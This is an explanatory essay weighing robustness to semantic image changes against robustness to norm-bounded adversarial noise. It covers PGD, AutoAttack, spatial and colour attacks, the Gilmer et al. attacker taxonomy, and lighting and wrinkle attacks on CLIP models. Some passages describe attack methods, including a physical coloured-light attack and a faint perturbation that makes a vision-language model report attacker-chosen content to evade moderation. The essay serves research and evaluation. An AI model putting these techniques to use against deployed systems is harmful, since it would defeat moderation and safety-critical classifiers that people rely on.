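# Does robustness to semantic changes matter more in practice than robustness to adversarial noise?

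## The two kinds of perturbation and how robustness to each is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Its robustness is how reliably it still labels the picture correctly when the picture changes in ways that should make no difference. For more than a decade, researchers have developed many methods for altering a picture so that a person still recognises the object but the classifier mislabels it. They call the altered picture an adversarial example.

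Some perturbations add a faint computed pattern to an image's pixels, while others rotate the image, recolour it or change its lighting. Researchers disagree about which kind deserves priority. One camp favours rotation, colour and lighting because real cameras and real attackers produce such changes. The other holds that a classifier that fails under tiny pixel changes is not robust, whatever else it withstands. Much of the disagreement depends on which changes each test allows and how it counts failures.

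CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives the picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker who wants the network to classify a dog as a cat could compute a pattern that changes each number by at most 8, which a person would hardly see. This is a noise-based attack. The attacker could also rotate the picture by 20 degrees, or shift its hue until the dog's brown coat is green. A person would notice either change at once but still call the animal a dog. A change like this, which a person could describe in words and which doesn't alter the correct label, is a semantic perturbation.

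Both kinds of attack assume a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker has full access to the network's internals, while a black-box attacker has access only to its outputs or no access at all.

### Noise within a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the noise-based attack the form that most later work uses. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little weight. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that solves

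maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a set of changes as a single number. Suppose a grey picture has four pixels and the attacker changes their values by 3, −4, 0 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 7. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed, which is 2. An ℓ∞ budget therefore permits small changes to every pixel, while an ℓ0 budget permits large changes to a few.

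*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 of the pixel range in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they are 4/255 and 3.0. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for a dataset are not equivalent. A pattern that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

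The standard way to look for the worst pattern is projected gradient descent (PGD). It runs as follows with the settings Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network (a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, seven steps, and a step size of 2).

1. Start from the original picture plus a random pattern within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
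3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step.

If a pixel value was 100 and the random start put it at 103, three upward steps of 2 would take it to 109, and the projection would return it to 108, the maximum allowed when ε is 8. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. PGD needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradient.

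PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst pattern. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The number of steps still matters, though. Their defended CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% accurate against PGD with 20.

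That percentage is the adversarial accuracy, or "robust accuracy" in many papers. It is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered pictures. A weak attack misses some patterns that would fool the network, so measured adversarial accuracy can only err by being too high. RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended networks, therefore uses an ensemble called AutoAttack and counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly after every attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks: two automated versions of PGD with different loss functions, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

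Scionis and colleagues object to testing at only one budget. Accuracy falls as the budget ε grows, but at different rates for different networks, so their accuracy curves can cross. When they moved ε away from the reference value in ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They also point out that a network that withstands faint changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which the common benchmarks leave out. A claim that a network is "robust to noise" is therefore incomplete without the norm, the budget and the attack.

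### Semantic perturbations and their parameters

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) defines a semantic perturbation as a function g(x, ε₁, …, εₖ) that takes a picture x and k parameters and returns a new picture. A parameter might be the angle of a rotation or the amount of a brightness change. The attacker's limit applies to these parameters rather than to the pixels.

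Their formula for brightness and contrast shows why this matters. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, each value v becomes (1 + c)·v + b, cut off at 0 and 1, where c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness. Setting c to 0 and b to 0.1 makes the picture slightly brighter. Every value, apart from those already near white, moves by 0.1, which is about three times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2 length of the change is around eleven times the budget of 0.5. The change is therefore very large when measured in pixels, although it is described by a single parameter of 0.1. A small rotation also changes many pixel values by a lot, because it moves edges across pixels.

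Mohapatra and colleagues observe that pixel noise is a special case of their definition, in which every pixel value has its own parameter. Formally, the two kinds therefore differ in how many parameters they have and whether those parameters mean anything to a person. A rotation combined with a shift has three parameters, the angle and two distances, while noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

The number of parameters also determines which search methods are practical. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width and height. Robustness to such changes is called spatial robustness. With only three parameters, they could try every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 per picture. Using the worst combination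 for each picture lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.62% to 2.80%. PGD-style gradient steps on the angle and shifts lowered it only to 62.69%, while taking the worst of ten random guesses per picture lowered it to 20.13%. The gradient method does worse because the loss has many low peaks where it gets stuck.

A spatial robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers searched. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023), for example, describes gradient updates for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. A good score under that method may reflect a poor search, at least for rotation. Even a grid search can miss a harmful angle between two of its points, a gap that formal verification is meant to close.

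Colour was among the earliest targets of semantic attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, converted pictures to a colour system that separates hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and brightness. They left brightness unchanged, because it carries the object's shape, and shifted hue and saturation each by the same amount at every pixel. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per picture, allowing larger changes in saturation as the tries went on. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a single random change of hue, was enough to cause a misclassification for more than 14% of the pictures.

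Generative models, which produce or edit images, then made it possible to test changes that have no simple formula. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, by Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, used face editors with an adjustable setting for each attribute, such as eyeglasses or age, and searched by gradient for settings that would make a classifier of male and female faces err. Adjusting nose shape alone this way reduced the classifier's accuracy to 14%, while the worst of ten random settings left it at 90%. With a different editor and five attributes, however, the worst of ten random settings lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did (to 32.8%, compared with 70.4%).

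*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker more freedom. It edited one attribute, such as changing black hair to blonde, then blended the original and edited faces inside the generator, with a separate blending weight for each entry of an internal layer. A person can still name the change, but the attacker searches over far more numbers than one hair colour, which makes the distinction between a semantic change and a computed pattern less clear. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) removed the limit on pixel changes for ImageNet photographs. One of its attacks steered a colourising network towards colours that caused misclassification, and the other transferred texture from another image. When the colours were unconstrained, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the photograph "tench", a fish,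 though a car was still plainly visible.

Bhattad and colleagues reported user studies in which people found the altered pictures realistic. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed this and similar studies and found that none provided statistically significant evidence of this. They proposed a stricter definition, in which human annotators must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of their rating for real pictures. In their own study, with 346 participants, three colour attacks and three attacks built on diffusion models (the current type of image generator) all failed the last condition.

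That result weakens the claim that these attacks go unnoticed, but they can still do harm, because a green dog is still a dog and the classifier mislabels it. Whether the attacker needs to avoid notice depends on the situation, so it belongs in the threat model.

### Average case and worst case

A second distinction, independent of the first but often confused with it, is how the tester picks the change. In an average-case test, the tester draws the change at random, and the score is the expected accuracy over such draws. In a worst-case test, the tester searches the allowed changes for the most harmful one, and a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every change the search tries.

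Even for the same kind of semantic change, accuracy depends heavily on whether the test uses random or worst-case examples. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 60.93% when each picture received one random rotation and shift, but 2.80% under a grid search for the worst case over the same range. Noise can also be random or worst-case. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that networks that fail under worst-case noise are relatively robust to random noise, and proves bounds for the cases in between.

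| | Noise | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | Random Gaussian noise; the noise group of ImageNet-C | Random rotations and shifts; the weather, brightness and contrast corruptions of ImageNet-C; most of ImageNet-P |
| Worst case | PGD; AutoAttack and the norm-bounded rankings of RobustBench | Grid search over rotations; searched hue shifts; optimised attribute edits |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the ImageNet test photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), so the benchmark covers both columns of the upper row. Blur and compression fit the scheme imperfectly. They count as semantic under the definition used here because a person can describe them, but they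 change the recording rather than the scene.

The score for each corruption is the network's total error over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, an early network used as the baseline. The overall score is the mean over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, scores 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. ImageNet-P uses short sequences in which a photograph slides, tilts or brightens slightly from frame to frame, and it measures how often the predicted label changes. Neither benchmark adapts its perturbations to the network under test, so both belong in the average-case row.

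Unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong are harder to place. Hosseini and Poovendran call them adversarial examples with zero perturbation. They are usually difficult because of something semantic, such as an odd pose or background, so they belong nearest the right-hand column. But there is no original picture and no parameter to limit. A collection of only the photographs that some network misclassified is also not a random sample of the world.

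The table is most useful for comparing scores from different tests. A PGD score and an ImageNet-C score differ both in the kind of change and in whether the tester searched for the most damaging one, so a gap between them cannot show which kind of change is more dangerous. Comparisons within the worst-case row also depend on the limits, such as 8/255 for pixels and 30 degrees for rotation. Both limits are conventions, and there is no way to convert one into the other. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which is addressed to the US Department of Defense, advises evaluators to report average-case and worst-case results side by side.

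### The usual remedies

The standard defence against noise is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

For each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs PGD afresh against the current network, then updates the network on the attacked pictures instead of the originals. The strength of the attack is important. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at a large budget, the network learned to handle that method's narrow range of patterns but had no resistance to PGD.

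Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at the same ℓ∞ budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a more demanding test than PGD. The attack still turns a correct label into a wrong one for roughly one picture in five.

The common remedy for semantic changes is data augmentation, which adds randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the pictures to the training set. It takes little computation and directly targets the average case. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with "worst-of-10" training, a form of adversarial training for rotations and shifts that draws ten random transformations of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training.

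| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | random | grid search | ImageNet: clean | random | grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation nearly solved the average case, but worst-case accuracy was still more than 30 points lower. On ImageNet, it barely changed worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised it by about 21 points. Combining worst-of-10 training with a vote over several randomly transformed copies of the input raised accuracy under grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

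Another weakness of augmentation is that it may teach the network only the changes it includes. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on colour-shifted pictures and raised its accuracy under their own attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, but they expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in their benchmark, ImageNet-C, because it is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

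## The case for putting semantic robustness first

The argument for giving semantic robustness priority starts from how people use and attack classifiers outside the laboratory. It has five steps.

1. An attacker usually has to keep the content of a picture intact, but does not have to hide that the picture has changed.
2. If the change may be obvious, large and crude changes are cheaper for the attacker than computed noise.
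3. Lighting, weather, viewpoint and wear produce semantic changes with no attacker present.
4. A deployed classifier will therefore meet harmful semantic changes more often than harmful noise.
5. Developers should deal first with the failures that their systems will meet most often.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the fullest case for the claims about attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They objected to papers that present defences against norm-bounded noise as security measures, but not to studying noise to learn how networks work. They recommended that researchers who say they are improving security start from what a real attacker of a real system can do, a recommendation broader than semantic robustness.

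### What an attacker has to hide

In the usual noise test, the attacker receives a random picture from the test set and may alter it up to a set limit. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. In practice, an attacker can often choose the picture or make one from scratch, so Gilmer's group sorted attackers into five classes by what they may submit and looked for a realistic scenario for each class.

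| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture, altered so that no person could tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | Passing a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
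| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The boxing match shows why attackers often have no reason to hide their changes. A program compares the pirate's stream with the copyrighted one and shuts down the pirate's stream if they match. Viewers have to be able to follow the fight, but they are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border around the picture.

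The disguised visitor also has to fool people, but in a different way from the noise attacker. The guards don't know everyone on the banned list by sight. They check only that each visitor's face is uncovered and that nobody behaves strangely. It doesn't matter how much a disguise changes the visitor's face, even if it makes them look like someone else entirely. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no original to stay close to, and a thief alone with a stolen phone only has to fool the phone.

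Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker would want to fool and could fool only with an invisible change (an indistinguishable perturbation), and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and can run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different picture.

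Five researchers conducted this search in 2018 and called their scenarios sketches, so it doesn't rule out such a case. The classes also overlap, since an attacker who is allowed to make any change that preserves the content can also add faint noise. The taxonomy therefore shows that attackers have other options, but whether they would prefer them depends on how much effort each option takes.

### The knocked-over stop sign

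Papers on noise defences most often use the example of a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues asked how else someone could get a car to miss the sign. Designing a subtle pattern takes expertise, and the pattern has to keep working as the light, the angle and the apparent size of the sign change. It also may not transfer to the model the car runs. Anyone can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works whatever the model or lighting, and the wind already knocks signs over.

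They made the same argument about other common examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could alter a number plate so that software misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and a misread plate makes that review more likely. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs works against the reviewer too. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it, whereas ordinary forgery can fool both the machine and the teller. An attack that fools only the machine is therefore less useful wherever a person checks the machine's work.

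The stop sign example, however, counts against relying on any improvement to the classifier, including semantic robustness. A semantic perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, but a sign lying face down in the grass can't be read, so a classifier that reports no stop sign has made no error that better training could correct. The car needs a map, or a rule for junctions where a sign may be missing, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers must build such safeguards anyway. The boxing match better supports the case for semantic robustness, because the content is still in the image and a better classifier would recognise it.

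### A noise defence tested on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a strong noise defence helps against an attacker who only has to preserve content. Their example is someone trying to post compromising pictures of a particular person despite a social network's filter. The victim has to remain recognisable, but the picture may look obviously altered.

They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a stand-in and required that the original digit remain clear. They used the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break it within that limit.

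One attack altered only the background and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as foreground if it lay within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and the attack could set all other pixels to any value.

Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle, checked the network's answer and tried again if the answer was still correct. It needed a median of 6 queries to find an error and used no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data.

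A larger budget would not solve the problem. The altered pictures were so far from the originals that a budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A network trained to give the same answer for every picture within that budget would have to label some real 8s as 3s. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that further progress under the usual rules was unlikely to stop such attacks.

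The random lines are better evidence for semantic robustness than the altered backgrounds. An attacker who can freely set hundreds of background pixels is still making pixel changes, though large ones confined to part of the picture. The 0% result shows that protection against small pixel changes does not extend to large ones. A person could describe a line across a digit in words and needs no skill to draw one. That supports the claim that crude changes take little effort, at least on small pictures of digits. The query count doesn't carry over directly to photographs.

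### The test set attack

The easiest attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and suggest it as a check on any proposed defence. It works against every classifier that makes errors on unaltered test pictures, including all the defences they surveyed.

A defence that lowers clean accuracy helps an attacker who picks ordinary pictures at random until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier errs on a share e of them, the attacker needs 1/e tries on average. The noise-defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues errs on 12.7% of unaltered pictures, so the attacker needs about 8 tries, compared with about 14 for the ordinary network that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The two networks differ in more than the defence, so the gap can't be attributed to the defence alone.

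People already do something like this for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts from users who had fooled it and who presumably had no special training. Some had photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone, and one picture showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

They argued from this that anyone who lowers a system's test accuracy should assume the system has become less secure. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed in the paper itself, saying that attackers also care how easily they can find and repeat an error.

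The attack only suits someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a website, so it is useless to the pirate, who has one particular boxing match to stream. A website can also ban a user after the first rejected upload, in which case the attacker wouldn't get 8 or 14 tries.

The objection also applies to semantic defences. Random augmentation lowered the clean accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network by ten points, so by the same reasoning it made the network easier to attack with unaltered pictures. Some noise defences now reduce clean accuracy less than they used to. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has slightly higher clean accuracy than Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary one, although an undefended network built with the same resources might be more accurate still.

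### Changes that no attacker makes

The third step of the argument is that semantic changes can cause errors without an attacker. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* that training on norm-bounded noise fails to capture real variation such as a change in lighting. They show a face-recognition network that misidentifies a person when the angle of the light, the hairstyle or the direction of the face changes.

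Road accidents provide more serious examples. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, to its highest level. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, including one in which a car struck and killed a pedestrian. The system should have detected that its cameras were impaired and alerted the driver, but it did not do so in time. The regulator also found crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

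These crashes show that the environment alone can cause serious failures, but they are weaker evidence for training classifiers to be semantically robust. Thick fog or direct glare can hide the car ahead from the camera completely, and then no classifier could find it. Radar or a reliable warning to the driver would help more.

Experiments on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, test changes that leave the object visible. CLIP, a family of such models, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a list of text labels and picking the best match.

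*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) placed three imaginary lamps in each scene and used an image generator to redraw the photograph as if they were lit. It set each lamp's position, brightness and radius either at random or by searching for the values that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bent each photograph as if it were printed on wrinkled cloth or paper and adjusted the brightness to match. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) added a single triangle of coloured light and searched over nine numbers that fix its position, size, shape and colour.

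All three groups used 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ten from each of 30 categories. The table gives the percentage that each model labelled correctly.

| Change to the photograph | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Relighting, random | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Relighting, searched | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
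| Wrinkles, random | 52 | 68 | 75 | 53 |
| Wrinkles, searched | 43 | 58 | 66 | 42 |
| Triangle of light, searched | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The random rows matter most for the claim about the environment, because nobody searched for harmful settings there. Random wrinkles reduced accuracy nearly as much as the worst wrinkles Hu and colleagues could find, and random relighting lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP and OpenAI CLIP by 26 points each. However, random image-generator settings are not a random sample of real-world lighting. The language model GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the originals at 3.65 on a four-point scale and that of the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from pictures that no camera would take.

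Zhao and colleagues also tried their attack with real light. They shone a flashlight through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out, and filmed the object with a phone on a tripod. Models misclassified a backpack as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. The equipment costs almost nothing, which supports the claim that semantic attacks are cheap, although the attacker first needs a model to search against. Zhao and colleagues show selected successes but give no overall success rate across objects. OpenAI CLIP, which did worst in their digital test, was among the models fooled less often by real light.

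Other semantic changes have very uneven effects. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) misled vision-language models by changing an object's pose and the viewpoint, and reproduced the effect with physical objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of tests for models that control robots, found that the models failed most when the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position changed, and were relatively resilient to changes in lighting and background. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four vision-language models lost accuracy only gradually under moderate blur but broke down under heavy blur. A developer can't infer from the CLIP results that lighting is the main danger for a robot, or that mild everyday changes will do as much harm as those in the table.

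The CLIP models are also old by the standards of 2026, but newer models still have trouble with some simple transformations. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) includes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell if one written character was a rotated copy of another. With added examples in the prompt, the model accepted 97.87% of the true pairs, but also more than a quarter of the false ones. However, recognising a rotation is a different skill from correctly naming a rotated object.

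### Frequent failures and costly ones

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, also called for priority to semantic changes, but they approached the problem by considering the whole system. They proposed that developers search first among changes that could arise naturally where the system operates, and train on the harmful ones. They still considered arbitrary pixel changes worth studying for security. They also stressed that "not all misclassifications are made equal", and their method for finding the important ones shows which step in the argument is weak.

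Their example was an automatic braking system that has to keep a car at least two metres from any obstacle.

1. Assume a perfect classifier, and work out in which road situations the car keeps its distance.
2. Assume a classifier that is always wrong, and work this out again.
3. Keep the situations that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. Only there can a classification error cause a collision.
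4. Generate pictures of those situations, varying the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness, and record which ones the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Check whether each error would actually bring the car too close.

The search found errors of both kinds in Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. In one misclassified picture, the other car was too far away to matter. In another, it was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, where missing it could cause a crash, but an error count would treat the two mistakes alike.

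A second experiment showed more clearly that an accurate network can still be unsafe. Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to spot cows on a simulated road, found obstacle positions and colours that led to collisions, and added misclassified pictures to the training set. The retrained network reached about 92% accuracy on its validation pictures. In the simulator, the car still hit the obstacle, though it braked earlier and hit it at a lower speed.

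Semantic failures may be more frequent without doing the most harm. Suppose glare makes a warehouse camera misread one parcel in a thousand, and a worker has to scan each of those again. Suppose also that once a year a thief uses a noise attack to redirect a valuable shipment. That one attack may cost more than all the glare errors together. The fifth step of the argument, which ranks failures by how often they occur, holds only if all failures do roughly equal harm or if the more frequent ones also do more harm.

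There is some reason to think noise failures can be unusually harmful, because the attacker may be able to choose the error. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes an attack that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 and makes a vision-language model report content the attacker chose instead of what the picture shows. The attack requires full access to the model, so it should be rarer than bad weather. But an attacker, unlike fog, could aim for a false description that gets a banned picture past a moderation system.

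Semantic failures can be as serious as adversarial ones, as the pedestrian's death in the Tesla case shows, and an attacker with a flashlight can also choose when to cause them. Neither kind of failure is reliably more harmful, so deciding which to prioritize requires an estimate of the harm each would do in the system concerned, even if semantic changes are more common.

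## The case for keeping noise attacks as a required test

Even if semantic changes cause most failures in use, a developer may still want every classifier to pass a noise test before release. Supporters of this rule have to show that vulnerability to noise is a serious fault and that the test detects it reliably, but not that noise attacks are common.

### A condition that every robust model has to meet

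The simplest argument is that noise attacks test part of what robustness means. A pattern too faint for a person to notice should not change how a classifier labels a picture of a dog, because the picture still shows the same dog. A classifier that switches its label to "cat" is therefore not robust, even if it handles rotation and rain well.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security research on language models is misdirected. They describe image classifiers as a simpler case, in which withstanding norm-bounded perturbations was necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and they say even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

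Scores on RobustBench support them. Bunzel reports that under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, accuracy averages 53.44% for 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, 32.12% for 38 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 46.69% for 30 ImageNet networks. These averages include weak early defences, but even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

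Passing the noise test doesn't guarantee robustness even to changes that nobody would notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

Whether a network needs to pass a noise test depends on the budget, which is how much the attack may change the image. A change of 8/255 per pixel is hard to see, so the correct label stays the same. A budget large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 can change the correct label, so failing at that budget isn't a flaw in the network. No available network withstands every attack within the usual budgets, so the test can only require a minimum score, which someone has to choose on grounds other than this argument.

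The same reasoning makes semantic robustness necessary too, since a dog rotated by 20 degrees is still a dog. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument when they called withstanding simple, random content-preserving changes a necessary step towards withstanding an attacker who searches for the worst one. The argument from necessity therefore supports keeping both tests, but it doesn't show which deserves more work.

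Critics reply that training models to pass the noise test has not made them robust in other ways. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-bounded problem as an easily measured exercise whose solution would also work on harder problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimised the measure itself and did not seem to work on those harder problems. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes failed even under small changes measured in other norms. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this failure to transfer among the main limits of adversarial training.

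This reply is a strong argument against making noise robustness a training goal, but a much weaker one against testing for it. Drivers, for example, have to pass an eyesight test even though practising on the letter chart would not make them drive better.

### An attacker needs only one weakness

A second argument comes from security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, a paper about formal guarantees of robustness, that most defences counter one particular attack, and that an attacker can often defeat a defence by finding a single way around it. Adversarial training stopped one-step attacks, so attackers switched to multi-step ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, countered those until new attacks broke it too.

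Suppose a developer trains a classifier to withstand only rotations, colour shifts and changes of lighting. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model can still run PGD, a noise attack available in public software libraries. The developer has left the model exposed to a kind of attack that researchers have known about for over a decade. This argument assumes that training on semantic changes does not also protect against noise, which can only be checked by measuring it.

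A developer who defends only against noise also leaves the system open to attack. Cullen and colleagues warn that guarantees for norm-bounded changes are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. If an attacker can fool the system by rotating a picture a few times, blocking noise attacks won't stop that attacker.

The security argument for noise tests is therefore strongest where attackers can no longer use semantic changes. For example, a passport office's software might straighten every photograph and correct its colours before classifying it. Rotating a photograph or changing its hue would then not help an attacker, but a faint adversarial pattern might survive both steps.

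### Rare errors that an attacker can find every time

Goodfellow, dissenting within the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, accepted that more common errors matter more in ordinary use, where nobody chooses inputs to cause errors. For security, he wanted to know how easily an attacker can find an error, whether they can trigger it repeatedly, and whether other models share it. When models share an error, an attacker can compute an altered picture on their own model and use it against a system they can't inspect.

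His example was the one-step fast gradient sign method. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so there are 2 to the power of 3,072 ways to move every value up or down by the full budget, and the method computes one of them. Someone drawing pictures at random from within the budget would practically never hit that one, but an attacker can compute it directly, and most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it.

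Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that made fewer than one error per hundred million ordinary inputs. This result supports keeping noise attacks as a required test. But the experiment also supports the other side, because the networks were already close to the best ℓ2 robustness possible at their error rate, so only a lower error rate could have made them much more robust. Nobody had shown that error rate and robustness are so tightly linked for real photographs.

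Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating the conditions in which they will be used. A realistic estimate usually lies between no attacker ever appearing and one always being present. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points, it improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds a/(a + b). For a 2-point loss and a 26-point gain, that threshold is 2/28, or about 7.1%.

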